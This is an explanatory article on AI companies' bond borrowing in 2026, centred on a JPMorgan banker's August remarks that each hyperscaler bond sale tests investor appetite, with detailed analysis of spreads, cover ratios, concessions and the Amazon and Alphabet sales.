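# JPMorgan's August 2026 view that each AI bond deal tests investor appetite

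## How do AI companies sell bonds, and how is demand measured?

Companies that build data centres for artificial intelligence now borrow a large part of the money for them, much of it by selling bonds. The biggest sellers are the large cloud computing companies, known as hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. On 27 August 2026 Matthias Reschke, JPMorgan's head of investment-grade finance in Europe, told Bloomberg TV that each new bond sale by an AI company would continue to test the price at which investors will buy. Traders use a few numbers to tell a good sale from a poor one.

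### What a bond pays

A corporate bond is a loan to a company, split into pieces that investors can trade. The company promises to pay interest (the coupon) and to return the principal on a fixed date (maturity). Bondholders get nothing extra if the company prospers, but they rank ahead of shareholders if it goes bankrupt. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows how a bond's yield falls as its price rises. A ten-year bond with a 4% coupon yields 4.00% a year to someone who pays its full face value. Someone who pays 90% of face value earns 5.31%, because they pay less for the same coupons and the same repayment at maturity. At 110% of face value, the yield is 2.84%.

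Traders split a company's bond yield into the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar maturity and the remainder, called the spread. They quote the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the ten-year Treasury yields 4.50% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.60%, the spread is 110 basis points. The spread is the extra yield investors ask for to lend to the company instead of the US government, so it excludes general changes in interest rates. This separation is slightly imperfect for AI borrowing, because the borrowing can affect Treasury yields too. CTV News (2026), carrying a Reuters report, named the surge in AI bonds as a leading cause of higher Treasury yields.

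Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. A grade of BBB- or better (Baa3 on Moody's scale) is investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield, or junk. The SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* says that a rating covers only credit risk, not the bond's price. A company can therefore keep its rating while its spread doubles. All five hyperscalers are investment grade, though S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, in July 2026.

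### From price talk to first trade

A large US company sells its bonds through a group of underwriting banks, usually in a single day. *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) describes the sequence. In the morning, the banks announce the sale and give price talk, a first suggested spread. A big sale has several tranches, each with its own maturity and price. Funds, insurers and other institutions place orders, often within hours, and the banks add them up in an order book. If orders comfortably exceed the amount on offer, the banks cut the spread, and some investors then shrink or cancel their orders. The banks set the final spread and divide the bonds among the remaining orders. *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani, 2022) describes four rounds of offers and replies, with secondary-market trading starting almost immediately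 after the last. Until the last round, orders commit no money and only state what an investor would buy at that spread.

Banks routinely cut the spread during a sale. Across 2,955 investment-grade bonds sold from October 2019 to December 2023, Hotchkiss and colleagues found that the average spread fell from 159 basis points at opening to 134 at final pricing. Orders peaked at an average of 4.4 times the amount on sale, then fell by 18.6%. Banks deliberately open with a high spread to build momentum and ensure they get more orders than they have bonds to sell. *Lifting the veil* (Wang, 2021) found that banks open with a lower price, which means a higher spread, when they are less certain. A big cut may therefore reflect a cautious opening as much as strong demand.

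European practice differs in some details. *Pre‑sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2018), part of the International Capital Market Association's handbook, distinguishes tentative "initial price talk", which may move either way, from formal guidance, which investors expect banks to tighten if they change it at all.

Some investors buy a new bond to "flip" it, hoping to profit from the difference between the issue price and the market price a day or two later. Siani found that resales in the first week come to about 20% of the average bond.

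### Cover ratio and concession

Nearly every account of a bond sale gives the cover ratio, which is investors' total orders divided by the amount sold. Murugaboopathy (2026) explained for Reuters that a ratio of three means investors ordered three dollars of bonds for every dollar sold. The peak cover ratio uses the largest total that orders reached, and the final cover ratio uses the orders that remained after the banks set the price. News reports often give one without saying which. For Amazon's $25 billion sale in July 2026, *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026) gives a ratio of 2.5, while GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* gives 1.6. Both are right, because orders peaked at $62 billion and ended at almost $41 billion.

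The other figure is the new-issue concession, the extra spread on a new bond over the same company's comparable existing bonds. ACT Wiki's *New issue premium*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, calls this extra yield a premium and quotes a usage in which "concession" means the opposite, a new bond that yields less than the old ones. Reporters covering AI debt use "concession" to mean the extra yield. Economists often instead compare the new bond's spread at sale with its spread in the first trades afterward. Siani found that this gap averaged 8 basis points, rising to 30 in the Covid crisis and 55 in the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

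In a hypothetical sale, a company wants to borrow $10 billion for ten years, and its existing ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 100 basis points.

| Stage | Spread (basis points) | Orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bonds, before the sale | 100 | none | none |
| Price talk | 130 | $40 billion | 4.0 (peak) |
| Final price | 110 | $25 billion | 2.5 (final) |

The concession is 110 minus 100, or 10 basis points (0.1%). On a $10 billion bond, that costs the company $10 million a year, or $100 million over the life of the bond. If the ten-year Treasury yields 4.50%, the company pays 5.60% in all, or $560 million a year, so the concession is less than 2% of the company's annual interest.

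The concession also misses any earlier rise in the company's spread, because it only compares the new bond with the company's old ones, which may have been getting cheaper for months. If the old bonds traded at a spread of 60 basis points a year earlier, the company's spread has nearly doubled, from 60 to 110, while the concession is still 10. If the sale then raises the old bonds' spread to 110, the next concession is measured from that level. A frequent borrower can pay a modest concession every time and still end up with a much higher spread.

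### Why the peak book flatters

In the invented sale, investors withdrew $15 billion of orders when the spread fell from 130 to 110 basis points. Some of them had wanted the bonds at 130 but thought 110 too little. Their orders were genuine, but at a higher spread than the company ended up paying. Others had ordered more than they wanted. A fund that expects the banks to allot one bond for every four ordered has a reason to order four times what it needs. ICMA lists this motive and two others: an investor may guess high before checking with colleagues, or may plan to resell part of its allocation quickly.

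Banks "scrub" the book by discounting or rejecting orders that look padded, though ICMA acknowledges that some inflation may remain. The final cover ratio is therefore a better guide to demand than the earlier figures, but still an imperfect one. A padded book can also hurt the seller, who may cut the spread further than real buyers will accept. Orders for Saudi Aramco's $12 billion bond sale in 2019 reached $100 billion at one point, over eight times the amount sold. GlobalCapital's *Order inflation takes blame for Aramco bond slide* reports that demand disappeared after pricing and the bonds fell below their issue price.

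Siani argues that investors have reason to report their true demand because they deal with the same banks repeatedly. That must limit padding in ordinary sales to some degree. But in November 2025, investors still pulled about 40% of their orders from several corporate sales after seeing the final price, according to The Star's *AI bubble, growth fears hit US credit markets* (2025). That is more than twice the average that Hotchkiss and colleagues found.

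A shrinking book need not be bad news. Hotchkiss and colleagues treat the peak book and the final book as two points on one demand curve to estimate how strongly orders respond to the spread. In their sample, a cut of one basis point reduces orders in the average book by about 0.8%. The invented sale loses 37.5% of its orders over 20 basis points, or about 1.9% per basis point. They read a strong response as a good sign for the borrower, because buyers who leave over a small cut would also return for a small rise, and they found that bonds with more responsive demand sold closer to their market value. They also found that demand responds less when the bond is larger, which is unfavourable for hyperscalers, whose sales are far larger than the sample's average bond of $859 million. But the withdrawal of padded orders would produce the same figures as the withdrawal of genuine ones. People outside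 the banks can't easily tell the two apart on the day, and how the bond trades afterwards is probably better evidence.

### Why companies with so much cash borrow

For years the hyperscalers hardly needed to borrow, because they paid for investment out of the cash their businesses produced. They also carried less debt than other firms. In *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) say this changed because AI investment grew so large. They report that by January 2026 free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, had fallen below capital expenditure. This means capital expenditure was more than half of cash from operations.

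Capital spending has since come close to taking all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. Murugaboopathy cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of about $750 billion in hyperscaler capital expenditure and $778 billion in operating cash flow. The remaining $28 billion would have to cover dividends, share buybacks and everything else. This can happen even to a healthy business. Amazon's operating cash flow over twelve months rose 30% to $148.5 billion, Gerut reported, while its free cash flow fell from $25.9 billion to $1.2 billion.

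AI companies borrow partly to cover the gap between spending and revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that its cloud business pays for land, power and chips six months to two years before they earn anything. The companies could sell shares instead, as Alphabet did in June 2026 to raise $84.75 billion. But new shares dilute existing owners, and most of these companies had plenty of room to borrow. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, put total debt at around one year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) or less for four of the five, with Oracle the exception. It also found that new debt rose from 9% of capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Most of the money still comes from elsewhere, chiefly the companies' own operations.

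Aldasoro and colleagues add that debt lets a company match its repayments to the long life of a data centre. This is true of the building but less so of the chips and servers inside it, which FactSet expects to make up about 60% of 2026 spending. Companies assume that this equipment lasts five or six years, far less than the term of a thirty-year bond.

### Counting the debt

In *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?*, a note from JPMorgan's asset management arm, Jackson and Liu (2026) put hyperscaler bond sales at $17 billion in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first six months of 2026. Sales have clearly risen, but published totals for roughly the same months of 2026 range from under $200 billion to nearly $500 billion.

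Some of the difference between these totals comes from the dates they cover. Murugaboopathy gives the same $194 billion for the period to 7 July, which includes Amazon's $25 billion sale that day, so the total for the first half alone would be about $169 billion. BNP Paribas put the hyperscalers' total at $220 billion by 10 August, the figure CTV News reported. Alphabet's sale of about $25 billion at the start of August accounts for nearly all of the increase from $194 billion.

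The choice of companies makes a larger difference. Murugaboopathy counts four hyperscalers, leaving out Microsoft, whereas Jackson and Liu count five. Since their totals are the same, Microsoft presumably sold few bonds or none. The $270 billion that Gerut gave in Fortune on 8 July is a Bank of America estimate for all AI-related bonds, of which hyperscalers made up $194 billion. The comparable figure for 2025 is $136 billion, so comparing $270 billion with the hyperscalers' $109 billion would exaggerate the growth. In a podcast recorded on 3 August, Goldman Sachs (2026) put AI-related debt at nearly $500 billion for the year so far. That total covers the whole AI ecosystem, including junk bonds, leveraged loans and project finance for data centres, and the hyperscalers' own bonds made up only about 40% of it.

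Totals also depend on which currencies they include. Amazon (2026) disclosed a sale of C$14 billion of bonds in June, which a count of US dollar bonds misses. Goldman Sachs's $194 billion for the hyperscalers is a global figure. Some published numbers measure outstanding debt rather than issuance. For example, Murugaboopathy also reports an estimate by the investment firm Sage Advisory that the hyperscalers have over $360 billion of dollar debt outstanding, which includes bonds from earlier years.

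These counts leave out a good deal of borrowing. Hyperscalers also rent data centres that other companies build with loans from private lenders. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes this kind of "shadow borrowing", which works much like debt but stays largely off the companies' balance sheets. According to FactSet, the five hyperscalers have about $820 billion in lease-related commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets, more than four times the value of the bonds they had sold in 2026 by early July.

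## What did JPMorgan say in August 2026?

Reschke works in the part of JPMorgan that helps highly rated companies sell bonds in Europe. The fullest written account of his 27 August Bloomberg TV interview is *Долговой бум ИИ проверяет инвесторов на терпимость* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Bloomberg TV broadcasts in English, so the Russian text is a translation and only weak evidence of his exact words.

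### The interview

According to ПРАЙМ, Reschke said the bank would keep testing the price levels at which investors can take part in AI companies' bond sales. He had no doubt that it would find such a level, because everything depends on price. Economists call this the clearing price. For a bond, it is the spread at which orders just cover the amount on sale. The test he described is the usual process of giving investors an indicative price and collecting their orders, repeated for very large borrowers that keep coming back. He also called rising premiums a clear signal, presumably that investors' appetite is under strain.

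Hyperscalers' bonds were trading at spreads about 55 basis points above those on other US corporate debt, which Reschke called a substantial premium. On $10 billion of bonds, the premium costs about $55 million a year. It is separate from the new-issue concession, so a hyperscaler could pay no concession and still pay about 55 basis points more than other companies. Why investors want the extra yield depends partly on which bonds are compared, and ПРАЙМ does not specify the index or whether the figure allows for differences in rating and maturity.

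Reschke expected some of the supply of AI bonds to come to Europe, a fairly safe forecast because much had already arrived. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) found that Amazon and Alphabet had been the year's largest issuers in the euro area's non-financial corporate bond market. Reuters' *AI Debt Sales Reshape Global Corporate Bond Markets* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to borrow about €50 billion in euros over 2026.

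The hyperscalers had good reasons to keep borrowing abroad. PIMCO's *The Credit Market Lens* compared dollar and euro bonds from the same hyperscalers and found the euro bonds less volatile. Because the same company has to repay both, it attributed the difference to heavier supply and more investor fatigue in the dollar market. Reschke's colleague John Servidea, JPMorgan's global co-head of investment-grade finance, told Reuters that borrowing abroad lets the companies wait longer between US bond sales and sometimes get lower rates. In September, GlobalCapital's *Don't fear the Reverse Yankees* described a rush of US companies into euro bonds, some of them paying larger premiums. The article covers US companies in general, so it fits Reschke's forecast only loosely.

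He also saw activity in neighbouring sectors, such as the utilities that supply data centres with power. These companies need money for the AI buildout too. Most counts of AI debt leave them out, but JPMorgan's analysts have included them. Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025) reports that the analysts identified 75 companies with close ties to AI, including the US utility Duke Energy, and that these companies made up 14% of the high-grade market, more than US banks did. An investor who buys utility bonds to avoid AI may therefore get less diversification than expected.

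### Where the reports differ

A short Chinese item, 东方财富网's *摩根大通：AI巨头发债考验投资者承受力* (2026), attributes the 55 basis points to Reschke. ПРАЙМ states the figure as a fact about the market and attributes only the words "substantial premium" to him. ПРАЙМ's version is probably more accurate, because it separates his remarks from Bloomberg's data throughout, but he accepted the figure in either case.

The reports also disagree about whose confidence Reschke was expressing. In ПРАЙМ's version, he says that "we", meaning JPMorgan, have no doubt, while in 东方财富网's he says that the market is not worried about whether the bonds will sell. The difference matters a little because a banker can speak with more authority about his own bank's expectations than about the market's. *JPMorgan*, by the Russian technology writer Darth Sahara (2026), also attributes the confidence to the bank.

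Darth Sahara adds that Reschke named no companies, deal sizes, maturities or yields, but this claim is third-hand because it comes from another site's summary. It also seems to conflict with ПРАЙМ's report, which lists all five hyperscalers, though that list may well come from Bloomberg's data and not from Reschke. All three reports agree on the main point, that the bonds will sell and the open question is the price.

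### Three claims in one remark

Reschke claims that AI bond sales will find enough buyers, that nobody knows the price beforehand, and that each sale reveals it. Readers can check all three claims against public records, though some more easily than others.

The claim that sales will clear is almost impossible to refute if the price can be anything, since somebody would buy an Alphabet bond that yielded 15%. The claim only means much if "clear" means that the company sells roughly the amount it wanted, in the public bond market, at a spread it is willing to pay. Evidence against it would then include a sale that was withdrawn, postponed or much smaller than planned, or banks left holding bonds they couldn't sell.

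However, some failures would never become public. If bankers warn a company that investors want too much, it can sell shares or borrow privately instead of opening a bond sale. Jim Fitzpatrick of the fund manager Allspring said in Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* that "no one wants to do that one deal that goes badly." An unbroken run of completed sales would therefore make demand look somewhat stronger than it is.

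The market can also close to everyone for a while. In March 2026, war in the Middle East stopped all new US bond sales the day before Amazon launched a $37 billion offering, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). That offering and a euro sale the next day attracted $158 billion in orders. Such a short closure hardly counts against Reschke's view, but one lasting months would, particularly if it affected AI companies but not other borrowers.

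Banks routinely cut the spread during a sale, so part of the move from price talk to final spread is predictable. Uncertainty about the price is better measured by how far a sale departs from that usual pattern. If AI sales kept finishing within a few basis points of the spread suggested by the company's existing bonds and a normal concession, there would be little left to test. Frequent surprises in either direction would support Reschke's view.

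The way bonds trade after a sale indicates whether the sale revealed their price. Siani found an average gap of 8 basis points between the spread at sale and the spread in the first trades, which can serve as a rough yardstick. If spreads on AI bonds regularly moved several times that far within days, without fresh news, the sale would have been a poor guide to what investors would pay.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold $25 billion of bonds days after listing its shares. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune, in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, that by mid-July those bonds traded at levels comparable to junk. The sale price may have overstated demand. But SpaceX's shares had also fallen 45% from their peak, so investors may instead have changed their minds about the company.

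The price revealed by a bond sale can also go out of date quickly. It applies to one amount on one day, and the sale leaves investors holding more AI debt than before. Stuart Chilvers, a fund manager at Rathbones, told Bloomberg it would be no surprise if one company's sale widened the spreads on another's recent bonds. Each sale can therefore change the spread investors demand in the next one. This limits how much anyone can learn from a single sale, though it is consistent with Reschke's expectation that the testing would continue.

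### What others at JPMorgan said

JPMorgan has no single view of AI debt, because the people there who discuss it do different jobs. Bankers like Reschke arrange bond sales for companies. Research strategists advise investors on which bonds to buy, under rules that separate them from the bankers. Fund managers at JPMorgan Asset Management invest clients' money, so they are among the buyers whose appetite the bankers' deals test.

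The strategists also treated price as the main issue, but they paid more attention to bonds that companies had not yet sold. In a 14 July note, which Ma quotes, they attributed the rise in hyperscalers' spreads to investors "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance". If they are right, spreads rise before the new bonds are sold, and trading in existing bonds also tests investor appetite between deals.

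JPMorgan researchers took a similar view in early August. They estimated that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026), a summary of their report by the news agency ANI. They attributed the recent weakness of AI bonds to investors' demands for better pricing, not to a shortage of debt capacity. Securities backed by data centres had held up better than the companies' own bonds, which the researchers took as evidence that the market was repricing in an orderly way and that the underlying businesses had not deteriorated.

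A team led by the strategist Erica Spear wrote more explicitly about investors' fatigue in a note of 7 August. 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the note, describes investors as worrying more about the long-term supply of bonds and less about the companies' basic ability to repay. After the market absorbed about $75 billion of extra bonds in June and July, some hyperscalers' spreads widened by around 15 basis points, but had since partly recovered. Spear's team read weak trading in SpaceX's and Amazon's bonds as a sign that investors were less willing to buy more. The team also expected prices to stay volatile, because nobody outside the companies knew when the next sales would come.

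Even so, Spear's team kept an "overweight" recommendation on Oracle, meaning that investors should hold more of its debt than the index does. Oracle's spreads were then close to junk levels. The team argued that the big technology companies deserved more trust than the market was showing, given their records, and so at least some of the extra yield was more than the risk warranted.

The fund managers were more guarded. On 5 August, Jackson and Liu predicted some "indigestion" but no credit crisis, because the hyperscalers' balance sheets were among the strongest in the index. They thought it sensible for the companies to borrow in other currencies, but also saw this as a tacit admission that dollar investors alone could not comfortably absorb the coming supply. That makes Reschke's expectation that more bonds would come to Europe less encouraging. Jackson and Liu also expected the supply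 to keep technology companies' spreads from falling far, which is a concern for anyone buying the bonds in the hope of a quick recovery.

Gabriela Santos, JPMorgan Asset Management's chief market strategist for the Americas, warned in an interview on 18 August that the concentration of AI risk had spread from shares to bonds, as 金融界's *摩根大通资管预警：AI集中度风险蔓延至债市* (2026) reported. Someone who owns both may be exposed to the same buildout twice. She advised investors to judge each hyperscaler's debt separately, partly because some of the borrowing now runs through special-purpose companies that pledge data centre leases as collateral. An average such as the 55-basis-point premium doesn't show how the debt differs between companies.

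Stephanie Doyle, a portfolio manager at the same firm, was keener to buy. She called the new bonds "an opportunity" in the Bloomberg Intelligence podcast episode *JPMorgan Is Wary of Another Big Leap in AI-Related Spending*. But she would see "a little bit of a red flag" if capital expenditure rose again at the rate it had from 2025 to 2026. So her willingness to buy depended on the companies' spending plans as well as the yield. The reports of Reschke's interview don't include a condition about spending plans.

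### The bank's own interest

JPMorgan earns fees from the bond sales that Reschke was describing. According to ПРАЙМ, he said the bank was among those that ran most of these deals in European currencies. In March it was the only global coordinator of Amazon's dollar and euro sales, in which at least 26 other banks had lesser roles. The banks earned $84.7 million on the dollar part, or about 0.23% of the $37 billion sold, and IFR expected them to earn more than €50 million on the euro part. JPMorgan also helped lead sales for Alphabet.

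This is a good reason to discount Reschke's confidence. A banker who said on television that his clients' bonds might not sell would make them harder to sell and would probably lose the next mandate, so Reschke would likely have expressed confidence even if he had private doubts. His forecast for Europe has a similar problem, because JPMorgan earns money when companies borrow there. Bankers told Bloomberg that they were urging technology executives to consider borrowing abroad, partly to avoid a glut in the US market.

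The bank's interest in the price is less clear. Underwriting fees normally depend on a bond's size and maturity, so JPMorgan earns about the same whether a company pays a spread of 100 basis points or 155, and mainly needs the sale to happen. Calling the premium "substantial" could help by persuading investors that the bonds are cheap, but it is also an awkward thing to say about clients who have to pay it.

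Reschke's view may still be right. Arrangers see orders that outsiders don't, so he may know more about demand than most commentators. Anyone can also check his claims against deal sizes, spreads and later trading. Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* likewise expresses no concern about access to capital and focuses on the price of the risk, but support from another arranger adds little. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, came to a similar view from the buyers' side, writing in July that investors might need wider spreads to absorb more hyperscaler debt. But Apollo would gain from wider spreads, so he isn't neutral either.

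JPMorgan also has its own money at risk. In late November, EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* reported that JPMorgan and Citigroup wanted investors to take on part of the credit risk of AI loans that the banks would keep. Such loans give a bank another reason to want a healthy bond market, because borrowers can repay them by issuing bonds. Jackson and Liu expect many data centre developers to replace bank construction loans with investment-grade debt once their projects are finished and earning money.

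## What did bond sales before the interview show about price and demand?

When Reschke spoke, very large AI bond sales had been taking place for ten months, and all the main ones had been completed. Even the weakest drew peak orders of more than twice the amount on offer. But spreads were rising, and Amazon's sale in July went badly and raised doubts about how much more investors would buy. A month later, Alphabet offered the same amount of debt as Amazon had and attracted almost twice as many orders.

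| Dollar sale | Size ($bn) | Peak orders ($bn) | Final orders ($bn) | Peak cover ratio | Spread on longest tranche (basis points) | Concession (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | 30 | 125 | – | 4.2 | – | – |
| Oracle, February 2026 | 25 | 129 | – | 5.2 | – | −15 to −5 |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | 20 | over 100 | – | over 5 | 95 (40-year) | – |
| Amazon, March 2026 | 37 | 126 | 119 | 3.4 | 130 (50-year) | – |
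| Meta, April 2026 | 25 | 96 | – | 3.8 | – | – |
| Nvidia, June 2026 | 25 | 85 | – | 3.4 | – | – |
| Amazon, July 2026 | 25 | 62 | 41 | 2.5 | 125 (40-year) | 13 to 19 |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | 25 | 115 | – | 4.6 | 130 (40-year) | 10 to 15 |

### Companies that sold twice

The early sales broke records. Meta's orders in October 2025 passed the $120 billion that CVS Health had attracted in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025). Oracle beat Meta's total in February. It also paid a negative concession, 5 to 15 basis points less than the estimated fair value of its bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. In June, the chipmaker Nvidia still drew roughly $85 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds in its first sale in five years, according to Mealha's *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first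 bond sale since 2021* (2026).

Comparing two sales by the same company is a fairer way to judge how demand changed than comparing different companies, because some companies are safer than others. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each appear twice in the table. Meta's peak cover ratio fell from 4.2 in October to 3.8 in April. Nearly all of the six April tranches carried higher spreads than in October, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026).

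Alphabet's two sales give the clearest measure of the price, because both included a 40-year bond. Particle.news' *Alphabet Raises About $32 Billion in Global Bonds, Including Rare 100-Year Note* puts the spread on the February bond at about 95 basis points. In August the spread was 130, or 35 basis points higher, which adds about $8.75 million a year to the interest on the $2.5 billion that Alphabet borrowed for 40 years. Peak orders hardly changed relative to the amount sold, going from a little over five times in February to 4.6 times in August, and in dollars they rose from a little over $100 billion to about $115 billion.

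The August concession probably accounts for only 10 to 15 of those 35 basis points. The rest had built up since February as Alphabet's existing bonds got cheaper.

Amazon's longest bonds are harder to compare because it sold a 50-year bond in March but nothing longer than 40 years in July. But analysts cited in CTV News' *US corporate AI debt surge tests investor limits as fatigue emerges* (2026) said the spread on Amazon's long-dated July debt, roughly 120 basis points, would have been about half that a year earlier.

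The cover ratio also depends on how much the company decides to sell. Amazon first planned to raise $25 billion to $30 billion in March and then increased the sale to $37 billion, according to Treasury & Risk. If it had sold only $25 billion, the same $126 billion of orders would have given a peak ratio of 5.0 instead of 3.4. Selling more bonds in response to strong demand therefore lowers the ratio.

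### Amazon's surprise in July

On Tuesday 7 July, Amazon offered $25 billion of bonds in eight tranches, maturing in three to 40 years. Few people had expected it back so soon after March. The highest forecast for that week's high-grade sales was $31 billion, according to Informa Connect's *And Then There Was One More*, a weekly market commentary. The actual total was $53.45 billion, or $28.45 billion without Amazon, so the forecasters were about right about the rest.

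Orders for Amazon's bonds peaked at $62 billion, then fell 34% to almost $41 billion after the banks cut the spreads by 20 to 25 basis points. Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026) reports a cut of 20 basis points on the 40-year bond, to about 125. Cuts of that size are normal, but the fall in orders was larger than the 18.6% average in the sample that Hotchkiss and colleagues studied. In March, Amazon had lost only about 6% of its orders, based on the reported peak of $126 billion and final book of $119 billion.

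The July orders were therefore unusually sensitive to price. They fell by about 1.5% for each basis point, nearly twice the average that Hotchkiss and colleagues found. By their interpretation, that would be a good sign for Amazon, unless many of the lost orders were padding.

Amazon also had to pay a larger concession, or extra yield, than most borrowers. Bank of America put it at 18 to 21 basis points on the longest bonds, Gerut reported, while Informa Connect estimated roughly 13 to 19 across the whole sale. The average for high-grade sales was 2.51 basis points in the first half of the year and 7 in the week Amazon sold. If Bank of America's estimate applies to the $9 billion of 20-, 30- and 40-year bonds, the concession on them costs Amazon around $18 million a year.

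The two estimates may differ partly because the spreads used for comparison changed during the day. By Bank of America's count, spreads on other hyperscaler bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day as investors learned of the sale. If Amazon's own bonds widened too, the concession would look larger measured against their morning spreads than against their evening spreads. Bank of America also thought the sale had helped lift the ten-year Treasury yield by eight basis points.

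Bank of America wrote that "investors are pushing back" and called the sale's overall performance the weakest by any hyperscaler since Meta's in October 2025. Meta's sale had drawn record orders, so the bank must have given weight to something else, probably the concession or how the bonds traded afterwards. It didn't think the pushback was very significant yet, because demand remained robust and investors already expected most of the spending. It was more concerned that the sale made future supply harder to predict.

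Amazon tried to reassure investors about the supply of new bonds. People familiar with the sale told Bloomberg that it completed the company's dollar funding for 2026 and that any further dollar sales would be "opportunistic". SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reports only that Amazon planned no more borrowing this year, which makes the promise sound firmer than it was. Investors who had just been surprised had reason to notice the exception, because it left room for Amazon to sell more dollar bonds.

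One investor told GlobalCapital that buyers were increasingly willing to wait for cheaper bonds because the same companies were likely to sell more. A fund that misses an Amazon bond can probably buy the next one, whereas it may wait years for another bond from a company that rarely borrows. If enough investors wait, their waiting lowers the price, because the company has to offer a higher yield to sell its bonds now.

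Amazon's new bonds held up fairly well at first. Two weeks after the sale, GlobalCapital found that the 30- and 40-year bonds had lost about two percentage points in price but that their spreads had barely widened, so most of the loss came from higher Treasury yields. By that measure, the bonds were priced about right despite the thin order book. SpaceX's sale in June had drawn $90 billion of orders, but its spreads then widened by up to 66 basis points. Amazon's bonds may have done worse later in July, since Spear's team at JPMorgan listed them among the bonds trading weakly in its note of 7 August.

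### Was Amazon's sale covered 2.5, 1.6 or 1.4 times?

Amazon's final cover ratio fell from 3.2 in its March bond sale to 1.6 in July. News reports often understated the decline by comparing the March figure with July's peak of 2.5.

| Amazon's cover ratio | March | July |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Final | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The peak ratio fell by about a quarter and the final ratio, usually the better guide, by half.

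Jackson and Liu, at JPMorgan Asset Management, give a third figure of 1.4 for a recent deal, but they don't name the deal or say how they calculated the ratio. If they meant Amazon's, 1.4 would imply $35 billion of orders, $6 billion less than the reported final book. They may have used a later count, after more investors had dropped out, or meant another sale, so 1.4 isn't a reliable measure of demand for Amazon's bonds.

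Even with orders at 1.6 times the size of the sale, Amazon had $16 billion more than it needed, but the real margin was smaller if the final order book still included padding. If a third of the book was padding, genuine demand was about $27 billion, just enough to cover the sale.

### Alphabet's sale in August

Conditions worsened before Alphabet sold its bonds. In late July it raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure to as much as $205 billion, more than double its 2025 spending, which helped set off a fall in AI bond prices. Alphabet also reported its first negative quarterly cash flow since it went public in 2004. The following week, a firm linked to BlackRock sold $12.5 billion of bonds to finance a Meta data centre in Texas. Early demand was so weak that the banks couldn't cut the spread from price talk, which is rare for a high-grade sale, according to a Bloomberg report carried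 by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

Alphabet opened a ten-tranche bond sale on Thursday 6 August. Price talk on the longest tranche, a 40-year bond, was 155 basis points, and some tranches opened as much as 40 basis points above Alphabet's existing debt. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said such sales needed higher concessions because investors' appetite was softening. He saw the Alphabet sale as a test of whether the banks could cut the spread without offering better terms.

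Orders for Alphabet's bonds reached about $115 billion, and the banks cut the spread on the 40-year bond to 130 basis points (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up*). Analysts estimated the final concession at roughly 10 to 15 basis points. This is consistent with the opening terms, since a starting premium of 40 basis points minus a cut of 25 leaves 15.

During the sale, Alphabet told investors through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. According to 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026), this was probably meant to calm worries about a flood of new technology debt. Alphabet had already sold dollar bonds in February, so the August sale fitted that schedule. Investors who believed the message could expect no more Alphabet dollar bonds until 2027. But the reports mention no limit on the size of each sale, and the message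 didn't cover other currencies, in which Alphabet had already borrowed heavily.

### Why did Alphabet get more orders?

The two sales raised the same amount 30 days apart, so they look like a natural experiment. They can also be compared by their coupons, given below as reported by the companies' law firms in Gibson Dunn (2026) for Amazon and Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

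| | Amazon, 7 July | Alphabet, 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Peak orders | $62 billion | $115 billion |
| Price talk, 40-year bond (basis points) | 145 | 155 |
| Final spread, 40-year bond (basis points) | 125 | 130 |
| Concession (basis points) | 13 to 19 | 10 to 15 |
| Coupon, ten-year bond | 5.300% | 5.450% |
| Coupon, 30-year bond | 6.100% | 6.375% |

Alphabet has a higher credit rating than Amazon, yet it paid a higher coupon at every fixed-rate maturity that both companies sold. Most of the difference on the longer bonds is probably due to Treasury yields, because the spreads on the 40-year bonds were only five basis points apart. Investors returned in large numbers for Alphabet's sale, but its borrowing costs were at least as high as Amazon's had been, so hyperscaler debt had not become cheap to issue again.

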